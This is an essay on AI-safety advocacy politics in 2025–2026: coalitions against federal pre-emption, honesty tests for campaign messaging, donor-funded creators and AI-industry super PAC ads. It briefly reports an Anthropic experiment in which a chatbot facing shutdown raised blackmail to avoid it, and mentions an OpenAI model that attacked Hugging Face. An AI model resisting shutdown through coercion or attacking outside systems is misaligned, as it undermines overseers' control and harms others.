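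The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early the next morning, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. That margin makes pre-emption look less popular than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, presumably because he could see it had already lost. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it, and each of them could have had a different reason.

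After this defeat, supporters of pre-emption began to offer something in exchange. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws, but in it he told officials drafting a federal law not to override state protections for children. The order did not stop the states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Three larger offers followed in 2026.

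| Proposal | What it offered | What states would lose | Who might be tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| House draft, 4 June | Duties on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year | Laws aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Groups that fear extinction |
| White House talks, June | National laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people, and age checks | AI laws | Child-safety groups and performers |
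| Senate draft, September | A duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models | AI laws | Groups that fear extinction |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the House draft. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar only state laws that target model development. California's 2025 law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans would probably be barred, while a state law on chatbots and children might survive. Groups that fear extinction would therefore lose the state laws most useful to them and get federal laws in return.

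The offer did not win them over. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that trade unions and consumer advocates also objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

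The White House offer was a harder test for the coalition. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in exchange for pre-emption of state AI laws, the administration would accept the Kids Online Safety Act, which parents had wanted for years, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Free-speech groups objected. A group that feared human extinction would have gained nothing from the deal, and states would have lost their power to regulate AI. But a parents' group that accepted it would have broken no promise, because the 2025 coalition had never discussed what its members should accept in exchange for pre-emption.

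*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government a power that groups like Handbrake badly want. Under the same draft, parents could lose state laws on chatbots.

Smith (2026) wrote in December, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, that the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard, which Congress had still not set. Anton Leicht told ChinaTalk that he expects both parties to enter 2027 feeling they "absolutely have to do something" about AI. The groups that defeated pre-emption in 2025 may soon have to agree on what they would accept in return for it, even though their interests differ.

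### One sentence and one lawsuit

FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The 30-word statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

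The signatories had to agree on much more than the opponents of pre-emption did, because the statement names a specific thing that nobody should build, rather than a general goal such as "safe AI". A signatory could not reasonably think it was about chatbots or copyright. Still, signing takes a minute, and the statement leaves out most of what a law would need, including who would enforce the ban, how anyone would measure public support, and whether the United States should stop before China does. Bannon and Rice could disagree on all of these points.

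Sanders and Casar had to fill some of those gaps in their bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI development, which goes beyond what the statement calls for. A conservative signatory could oppose the bill without contradicting what they signed.

The third coalition is a group of nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), they want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

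This was a big change for Public Citizen. Sixteen months earlier, when the Senate removed the moratorium, the group's spokesperson told CNN that states could go on protecting Americans from AI's harms. The lawsuit treats human survival as a consumer issue. This is frame extension in an unusual direction, since groups that fear extinction have more often adopted the concerns of consumer groups than the other way around.

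Quoting the companies also lets the plaintiffs avoid arguing over how likely extinction is, because they can all agree that executives have warned of it while continuing to build AI. But they had to agree on the defendants, the legal claim and the remedy, because a court requires all three in writing. They also chose to sue under California's unfair competition law, which normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, so a case about future harm to everyone may depend on whether a plaintiff has past expenses to show.

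| Coalition | What members had to agree on | What they could disagree about | What could divide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of pre-emption, 2025 | Congress should not block state AI laws | What those laws should say, and why | An offer that suits only some members |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Nobody should develop superintelligence yet | Enforcement, China, every other AI issue | A bill with details |
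| Public Citizen lawsuit | The defendants, the claim and the remedy | How likely extinction is | A settlement offer |

Only the opponents of pre-emption have won so far. They had the easiest task, because they just had to keep things as they were and could disband afterwards.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues against building a popular movement. He thinks too few people will march about losing control of AI, so a movement has to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and technology companies. In his view, those causes are simpler and more attractive to politicians, and they can take over the movement. He expects their pull on the movement to get stronger as the 2028 presidential election approaches.

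He also thinks a movement will demand poor policy. Supporters unite around a specific request and tend to see any change to it as a betrayal, but the most useful AI policy will keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. The risk of extinction can't be tracked that way, so a politician can pass a loosely related law and plausibly claim to have answered the public's worries.

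A coalition can also be accused of *astroturfing*, or faking grassroots support. Leicht believes the campaign against pre-emption succeeded because senators thought the opposition was genuine. A politician has little interest in 5,000 votes from an anti-AI group, but may take those 5,000 people as a sign that many more voters feel the same way. If it emerges that donors assembled the group, politicians can no longer read it that way, and they may start to doubt people who complained unprompted. Leicht says PauseAI's involvement avoided this problem in 2025 only because its contribution "paled dramatically" beside the push that Bannon led.

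Leicht's last worry is that one embarrassing protest could damage experts who have spent years earning officials' trust. Studies of other movements suggest that militant activists can help moderates, provided the public can tell the two apart. Leicht doubts that it could in AI safety, where researchers and protesters often share funders.

Leicht would prefer a variety of narrow groups that each speak for particular people. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-made child abuse material. He suggests that other groups could speak for workers, or for artists on copyright.

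McCoy calls this kind of caution "anti-politics". He told Transformer that if the AI safety movement does not take politics seriously, "its concerns will be left out" of the laws Congress will write anyway. He also argues that campaigns should centre on people AI has already harmed, because they will fight hardest.

Leicht's own forecast for 2027 supports McCoy's premise, because if the next Congress is determined to pass something, staying out of the argument will not keep simpler causes from shaping the law. Both men also want to hear from many of the same people, since Leicht's narrow groups of workers, artists and young people closely resemble McCoy's constituencies. They disagree about how closely AI safety organisations should work with these groups. Both should be satisfied if a nurses' union decides for itself to support licensing, but a nurses' group created by AI safety donors would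 prove Leicht's point.

Groups that avoid organised movements may still be accused of astroturfing. da Rui and Fournes write that parts of the industry portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, although residents started many of those campaigns. Leicht cites the Brexit campaign as a coalition that could not move on to another issue, but this example is weaker now that Nigel Farage has gathered many of the same voters around immigration. This shows that a movement can change its demands, though not that the new ones will be any wiser.

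The argument about outdated demands is the hardest for Handbrake to answer. The licence it calls for would apply only to models larger than today's largest, so a company could make a smaller model more dangerous through better training without needing a licence. Handbrake could base the licence on what a model can do instead, but it would then have to explain to thousands of people why they had signed a petition for the wrong thing.

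### Whether allies have to understand the danger

Some people who fear extinction are wary of coalitions because they need to ask for so much. They may want governments to forbid private individuals from owning more than a handful of advanced chips, or to negotiate a halt with China. Such measures look absurd to a legislator who imagines superintelligence as a more helpful chatbot. If the necessary law were modest and already drafted, they would welcome any ally with votes. But an ally who joined over water use or copyright has little reason to defend a drastic measure once a minister calls it extreme.

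Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who understand the situation poorly. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate how well the public can follow complicated subjects.

The pre-emption fight suggests that understanding the danger matters less when the goal is to block something. Senators did not need a view on superintelligence to keep state laws in force. A treaty to halt AI development would require governments to make large sacrifices for many years, even after media coverage faded. A coalition for a treaty therefore has to teach its members about the danger as well as recruit them. It could do this at joint meetings, although parents who came to talk about chatbots may not want to hear about extinction.

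### What the allies have to settle

Members first have to choose between one shared demand and a platform that includes something for each of them. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, argues in comments collected with *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* that a precise demand protects a movement from capture. Anyone who wants to use the movement for another purpose has to change the demand, and the members will notice. A platform attracts more groups, but a politician can grant the easiest item on it and claim to have listened. With a single demand, people it does not help have no reason to stay. Handbrake could ask the union and the parents to support its licence jointly and leave each free to campaign separately on other issues.

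Coalition members also have to decide whether to issue a joint message or separate ones. Da Rui and Fournes base their division of labour with ControlAI on the work of Bill Moyer, a strategist who thought movements need citizens, organisers, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels. Separate messages let parents talk about chatbots and Handbrake talk about extinction, each to people who will listen. But if one member tells reporters that AI is useless hype and another says it may soon outwit humanity, AI companies can quote each against the other. A joint message avoids that, but in trying not to offend anyone, members may well settle on a phrase as vague as "safe AI".

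The choice of speaker can matter as much as the words. Benford and Snow write that campaigners for nuclear disarmament put former defence insiders, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll, on stage at rallies because nobody could dismiss an admiral as ignorant about weapons. People who resign from AI companies now play the same role in AI campaigns. John Sherman prefers an "army of surrogates" who talk to their own neighbours. These speakers suit different audiences, so an organiser who has both can use both.

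Experts may refuse to appear, however. Fournes says that people like Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position, which makes the group's support look smaller than it is. Bengio did sign FLI's statement, which demands something at least as drastic as a pause. Fournes also points to the gap in resources, since FLI spent $17 million in 2024 and PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years. This is PauseAI's account, and Bengio may have other reasons. Leicht would probably call the distance sensible because it lets officials distinguish the scientist from the protesters. An organiser can ask such an expert to sign a text or brief a legislator, and ask other people to march.

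Before negotiations begin, members need to know which parts of a bill they will not trade away. Blackburn's compromise fell apart soon after Cantwell judged it by whether it would protect children, Blackburn's own stated purpose. A coalition can set a test like this in advance. It also has to decide whether members will defend one another's conditions. Giving every group a veto lets the coalition block bills, but it may never pass one. If no group has a veto, a government can satisfy the members one at a time, starting with the one whose demands are easiest to meet.

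PauseAI tries to stay cross-party by choosing language and partners that it thinks will be acceptable across the political mainstream. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". After Coxon's resignation, Fournes urged people to contact conservative politicians in particular, and suggested telling Trump that a treaty with Xi Jinping could win him the Nobel Peace Prize. This appeal might persuade Trump, but it could also annoy supporters who joined because of Sanders.

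Having one sponsor from each party is not enough, as Obernolte and Trahan found. A group also can't control who takes up its cause. Sanders has introduced both the data-centre moratorium and the ban on superintelligence, which makes it easier for Republicans to dismiss either as socialism. A group can respond by looking for Republican sponsors and refusing to endorse candidates. But if it never endorses or opposes anyone, politicians have less to fear from its voters.

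Finally, members should know what would make them leave. PauseAI has a firm rule that it publicly breaks with anyone who advocates violence, and it can withdraw a local group's right to use its name. Other cases are less clear. A group that leaves over a phrase in a press release will find it hard to recruit allies next time, while one that stays too long may appear to support a law it opposes. Handbrake could tell the parents at the start that it will support age limits on chatbots but fight any bill that offers them in exchange for a ban on licensing. If the government makes that offer, the parents can accept it and Handbrake can leave without either having deceived the other.

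## Being honest about motives, facts and funding

Handbrake can explain itself to the parents in person, but not to people who see its posters at a bus stop. Many of those people will assume that a group that warns about lost jobs is mainly worried about jobs.

Choosing an argument to suit the audience is ordinary politics. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered evidence for the British campaign against the slave trade, cared most about the enslaved Africans. But many MPs valued the trade as a training ground for sailors, so Clarkson used ships' muster rolls to show, in *An Essay on the Impolicy of the African Slave Trade* (1788), how many sailors the trade killed. Few people would say he deceived Parliament, because he thought the sailors' deaths mattered, he counted them carefully, everyone knew he wanted the trade abolished, and abolition would have saved sailors too.

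Clarkson's case suggests four tests for a group that picks a harm because it appeals to people:

- *Belief*: the group thinks the harm is real and worth acting on.
- *Accuracy*: its claims are true, and so is the impression they give of the harm's scale.
- *Openness*: its primary goal is easy to find, and it tells its allies what that goal is.
- *Remedy*: its demand would help with the harm it advertises.

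### Arguments for and against each test

A group that fails the belief test is asking people to give up evenings and money for something it privately thinks trivial, and it will probably desert them when the issue stops being useful. Its motives don't change whether its arguments are sound. Barristers argue for clients they doubt, and a true figure about fraud is still true when the person quoting it is thinking about superintelligence. But a jury knows that barristers are paid to take a side, while supporters usually assume that campaigners mean what they say. Outsiders can't observe a group's beliefs directly, but they can check whether it keeps anyone working on an issue after the issue stops producing meetings with MPs. To pass the test, Handbrake's director only has to think age limits on chatbots are worth having, even if human survival matters more to them.

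Disputes about accuracy are mostly about scale, because almost nobody defends false claims. ControlAI's figure of a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud was real but gave readers very little information. Campaigners can reply that a poster has room for six words and that their opponents won't add footnotes either. They can also object that the test favours harms that are easy to count. The Internet Watch Foundation can count abusive videos, but nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction against past cases. A fair version of the test would allow such estimates if campaigners say whose they are. It would be accurate to write "A senior Anthropic researcher puts the risk above 10%", but "You have a 10% chance of being killed by AI" presents one person's judgement as a measurement.

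Openness matters because people who join a group, or plan a campaign with it, need to know its ultimate goal. But talk of extinction puts some listeners off, and a parent who is put off may miss out on help with a real problem. "Easy to find" is also vague enough to abuse, since a group can put its goal on a page nobody reads. Handbrake could remove the doubt by printing one line on every leaflet: "We also campaign for an international halt to superintelligence." It would lose some signatures, mostly from people who would have minded not being told.

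The remedy test protects people who sign because a poster shows empty desks and who expect the demand to save some jobs. An organiser might object that one harm can fairly illustrate a wider failure. For example, the Online Safety Act went far beyond the Instagram posts that Molly Russell's father had talked about. Nobody was cheated, partly because the act did cover such posts. It is harder to say how much a demand must reduce the harm, but a campaigner can at least state how it would do so in a sentence that a sceptic could check.

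### When selection becomes manipulation

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) starts from a presumption against deception. Bok asks whether people who want to deceive could justify it publicly to reasonable people, including those they would deceive. Consulting their own consciences or like-minded colleagues isn't enough, because people who deceive for a cause tend to overrate the good they will do and overlook the damage to trust.

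Suppose a newspaper got hold of Handbrake's planning memo. Most supporters would not mind if it read "We lead with jobs because more people sign, and our website explains that we mainly fear extinction". But if it read "Don't mention extinction to the union until after the vote", the union would be furious, and the memo's writer would have known that at the time. Bok's test does not settle every case, because reasonable people disagree about what they would tolerate. The approval of Handbrake's own members counts for little, because they would forgive a lot.

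In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls similarly allowed people to argue from what they take to be someone else's beliefs, provided they say openly that they are doing so. An organiser who thinks data centres' water use is trivial could therefore tell residents, "If water is your concern, here are the figures for this site," but not, "Like you, I'm here about the water."

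Whether message testing counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), argued that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that they themselves accept. On this view, an organiser manipulates parents by making them more frightened of chatbots than the organiser thinks they should be. An organiser who shares the parents' fear does nothing wrong by choosing to talk about it, even if a survey prompted the choice.

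Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) is stricter. It points out that manipulators can use true statements and good arguments. They are still manipulating if they don't care whether the arguments are good and would switch to bad ones that worked better. A group that leads with whatever polls best comes close to this description. It could reply that it only tests messages it already believes, so it uses polls to choose among good reasons, never to replace them. That defence becomes believable when the group drops a popular message after learning that it was wrong.

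### Whether silence about extinction is dishonest

Gabriel Alfour's rule is that people in AI policy who fear extinction should say so. It is stricter than any of those above because Alfour thinks honesty matters in itself. Alfour also applies it to governments, arguing that if the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute care primarily about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends does not mention that risk.

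A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could answer that a little reticence is justified if it lowers the risk that everyone dies. If a campaign about fraud wins powers that a government can later use on dangerous models, and a campaign about extinction wins nothing, then the candid group has protected its own integrity but left other people at greater risk. Alfour accepts that someone with certain beliefs can make this case, but disputes the facts behind it. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament are meant to show that candour works, which would mean that groups don't have to choose between honesty and results. The consequentialist also has to consider the damage if the group is found out, and allow for Bok's warning that people in this position misjudge the balance of benefits and harms in their own favour.

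Others would say that Alfour asks too much, because speakers don't have to give every audience all their reasons. For example, a councillor who wants cycle lanes mainly because of climate change can tell a residents' meeting that the lanes will make the road safer. The residents can judge that claim for themselves, and knowing which reason matters most to the councillor would be of little use to them.

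This seems right about the residents, but whether it holds for other listeners depends on how much they rely on the speaker. People reading a poster can weigh its claims without knowing who is behind it. A union that lets Handbrake negotiate for it is trusting Handbrake to want roughly what it wants, and so is a volunteer who gives up a year. The openness test therefore requires a group to tell its allies its goal directly, but only to make that goal easy for the public to find. Alfour would fail a leaflet about jobs that did not mention extinction, but the leaflet would pass the openness test if the group's website was clear about its goal and the group had told the union everything.

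### Three invented campaigns

The group Hang Up campaigns against scammers who rob grandparents by cloning their grandchildren's voices. Its founders mainly fear human extinction from AI, but they would want to stop these scams anyway. They quote the number of cases police recorded alongside the total for all fraud. They want companies that sell voice-cloning tools to check that each speaker has consented. Their leaflets state their wider goal, and they explained that goal to a pensioners' charity before asking the charity to join.

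Clean Taps campaigns against a data centre outside a small town over its water use. The group's figure comes from the planning application, and blocking the building would save that water. But its organisers think the amount is trivial. They oppose the building because they want to slow AI down, and they have told nobody in the town this. When the developer offers a cooling system that uses almost no water, they give vague technical reasons to persuade residents to reject it. The residents lose a deal that many of them would have accepted.

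The third campaign is Handbrake's own, with its posters of empty desks.

| Campaign | Belief | Accuracy | Openness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Up | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clean Taps | Fail | Pass, until the developer's offer | Fail | Pass, until the developer's offer |
| Handbrake's posters | Pass | Disputed: nobody knows how many desks AI will empty | Pass, if its website and its staff explain the halt | Disputed: a licence would not restore jobs already lost |

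A fact-checker might miss the problem with Clean Taps because the group does well on the two tests that an outsider can check from its leaflets. Handbrake's case depends on the words around the picture. If a poster shows only the desks and "Sign now", readers are left to assume that the petition would protect their jobs, whereas explaining how a licence could protect jobs gives them a claim they can argue with.

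### What happens when people find out

Psychologists use the term *persuasion knowledge* for what people know about attempts to influence them. Someone who spots a hidden motive starts to judge the messenger as well as the message. Michael Pfau and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), an experiment with messages from groups whose names hid a corporate sponsor. The messages moved opinion in the sponsor's favour, but when the researchers revealed who the sponsor was, the benefit disappeared and people thought worse of the company.

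Hiding a motive may do a group more damage than the motive itself. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier told people about companies that supported good causes, and varied the reasons the companies gave. When a company obviously stood to gain, people judged it more harshly if it claimed to be acting only for the public than if it admitted that it would benefit. A group like Hang Up might therefore lose little by stating its wider goal.

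Exposure can also hurt other groups. Edward Walker and Andrew Le found in *Poisoning the Well* (2023) that when people learned an advocacy group was a front, they trusted other advocacy groups less. If a newspaper exposed Clean Taps, people might trust honest residents' groups less.

None of this guarantees that a hidden motive will come out, or that people will notice a disclosure. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news-style article that a company had paid for, with a disclosure label. Only 17, or 7%, recognised it as advertising, and those who did thought less of it. In a second, eye-tracking experiment, 90% of readers noticed a label in the middle of the article, but only 40% noticed one at the top.

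General warnings about fake comments do not help much. Thomas Zerback and colleagues showed 2,353 people comments that imitated a Russian campaign to fake popular support (*The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, 2021). The comments shifted opinions even among people who had received a general warning beforehand. Only a warning that rebutted the comments' specific arguments worked, and its effect soon wore off.

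So concealment often works in the short run, and these experiments give an organiser who cares only about results little reason to be honest. They also mostly concern sponsors with money at stake. People may be more forgiving of a campaigner who hid a fear of the end of the world than of one who hid a job at an oil company. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment measuring how many supporters of an AI campaign stay after being told the group's primary goal. Handbrake could run one by including the line about a halt on a randomly chosen half of its petition pages.

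### Andrew Ng's accusation

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the education company Coursera, accused campaigners of this kind of opportunism in a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objected to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". When he hears an argument against AI, he also asks whether the people making it have been consistent or are promoting whatever they think will sway people at the time.

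Ng relied on a large study by an unnamed "UK group". He said that extinction had largely failed as a message, that warfare and the environment did better, and that job loss and harm to children also motivated people to act. He seems to be describing Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial, but it did not test harm to children. He may have combined its findings with those of the American study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did test it.

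If Social Change Lab is the group he meant, it was open about its purpose. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their willingness to act, and promised to test which harms to emphasise to close it. Clean Taps could never have published such a document. Message testing is also a long-standing practice in this field. Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made a similar complaint about earlier surveys, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. Those surveys found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Both phrases describe the same fear, so there is nothing sinister about choosing the one that suits the audience.

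Ng's complaint has more force against a group that changes which harm it emphasises whenever the polls change. Such a group might pass the accuracy test each time, and each harm might be real, but its supporters could not predict what it would do next. It would fail Ng's test of consistency and count as manipulative on Gorin's account. PauseAI US would pass Ng's test because it has kept the same demand, even though its members have many reasons for supporting it.

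Ng also thinks exaggerated fears lead to bad rules, and he gives nuclear power as an example. He says oil companies spent years making people afraid of it, and that the resulting shortage of nuclear plants led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. He gives no evidence in the letter about the oil companies. The comparison would be a fair warning even without them, because people can overestimate a danger whatever the motives of those who describe it. But warnings can also be right whatever the motives behind them, as with asbestos. Ng therefore needs evidence that the fears about AI are exaggerated. He offers some on data centres and on employers who blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but he hardly argues that the fear of extinction is exaggerated.

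Testing messages can even lead a group to say more about its main fear. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a research firm, played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal focus groups, whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophe, so anyone who hears the whole message knows what the group fears most. Focus groups are small, though, and Engagious measured reactions to the message, not whether anyone acted on it.

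### Donors and paid creators

Other critics say a few rich people have paid for the alarm about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, were also early investors in Anthropic. Pro-industry political funds accuse the movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now has his own political fund, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

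The accusation fits some demands better than others. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow might well help Anthropic, so a group that takes money from Anthropic's investors and asks for such rules should mention the connection. But a halt to superintelligence would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, denied that campaigners were trying to help the companies but saw "a real risk" that many were too close to them to propose anything that would seriously hurt them. If so, the donors' influence would show up in demands that groups never make, which are much harder to spot than exaggerated claims.

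Some accusations about funding have little evidence behind them. Wealthy investors have claimed that China pays Americans to oppose data centres, and WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes the idea as spreading "despite a lack of evidence".

Since 2025 the movement has also paid people who make online videos. ControlAI drew far more views this way than through its own YouTube channel, whose videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of what they made in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

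A paid video can still be honest, and these schemes leave creators some freedom. The Frame Fellowship's condition covers automation at work as well as catastrophe. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us" and has also interviewed critics of the industry's hype. A sponsor that wanted only creators who would repeat its views would not have chosen him. But a viewer who learns about AI from five creators may think they reached the same conclusion independently, when one donor paid them all. A label on each video would not correct that impression, even if viewers noticed the label.

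Accuracy suffers more from the competition for views. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. Few people watched the video until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. The new title turned a minor part of the experiment into the headline, and someone who saw only the title might think a chatbot had killed a person.

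The industry pays creators too. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, an investigation first published in WIRED, reports that Build American AI offered them deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to a political fund that prominent technology figures support. A staff member at the marketing agency said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. One suggested line had the creator say "I just learned" that China was working hard to overtake the United States in AI, which passes off a scripted message as the creator's own discovery. By comparison, the Berkeley fellowship told its creators how much to say about AI, and FLI and ControlAI discussed their spending with a reporter.

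### Election advertisements that leave out AI

The AI industry's biggest political spenders have mostly campaigned on subjects other than AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it stays independent of the candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation by the group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Two of its offshoots ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

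The reports about Leading the Future are true, but its opponents use similar tactics. Public First Action, which wants stricter AI rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, funds separate super PACs for each party. These ran advertisements that praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that groups funded by the AI industry used bland names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, and that most of their advertisements in Texas did not mention AI.

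Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, predicted that anything Leading the Future said would "almost certainly be dishonest", because an unpopular industry has to talk about something else. The advertisements fail the belief test, because the same donors paid to praise one candidate for fighting MAGA and another for belonging to it, and they can hardly think both were worth electing for those reasons. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the groups back candidates who already agree with them on AI, so their advertisements only have to win the seat. A defender could therefore argue that the advertisements pass the remedy test, since voters who want a MAGA warrior will get one and the candidate may keep every promise in the advertisement.

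Funding disclosure is poor but not absent. Federal filings name Leading the Future's donors, whereas Public First Action does not have to name its own. In a complaint, the Campaign Legal Center alleges that American Mission and Think Big sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies that hid who was really being paid (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Disclosure might well change how voters react. In an experiment with election advertisements, Travis Ridout and colleagues found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by candidates, and that telling people about the groups' donors removed the advantage (*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, 2015).

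The main exception was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where voters could tell from the advertisements what the two networks disagreed about. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored a law that makes large AI companies report safety incidents. The networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). An early advertisement from the OpenAI side attacked state laws like his for creating a "chaotic patchwork" (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026). The Anthropic side praised him for writing the law (Wieder, *'I got crushed'*).

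Think Big switched to immigration in its next advertisement, which said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building technology for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, while working at the software company Palantir. City & State (2026) reported that his time there overlapped with a Palantir contract with ICE. Bores said he had never worked on that contract, and his campaign called the advertisement "false and defamatory". Whoever is right about the contract, a group founded to oppose AI regulation was presenting itself as an opponent of deportations. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same AI law, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed AI regulation.

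The general election is just as hard to interpret. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these funds backed lost, and Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's fight against regulation. But if most of the advertisements did not mention AI, the results do not show what voters think about it.

### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

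Reports that OpenAI secretly funded a child-safety coalition are partly right. OpenAI and the charity Common Sense Media had proposed competing ballot measures in California on children and chatbots. On 9 January 2026 they publicly announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The committee behind it had "sponsored by OpenAI" in its registered name. That name appears in a state filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), where anyone who knew to look could have found the connection.

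Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports the San Francisco Standard's finding that the coalition's outreach and website left out OpenAI, and that some groups had lent their names without realising whom they were joining. OpenAI had pledged $10 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Mysterium VPN, a privacy company whose blog retells the Standard's story, adds that the February emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in small print on an attached flyer. Of the 14 organisations listed at the launch in March, two resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and another first heard of it from the reporter.

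The coalition therefore passes half of the openness test but fails the more important half, because it left out a fact its allies would obviously have wanted. If those allies read flyers the way Wojdynski and Evans's participants read web pages, not many of them would have noticed the small print either.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI believed in the cause. Its lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Since the coalition's launch, however, the company has written to California's governor in support of another bill on children and companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026) and, in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, pledged $2 million for research. It might have done so because it had changed its mind, or only because it wanted to look caring.

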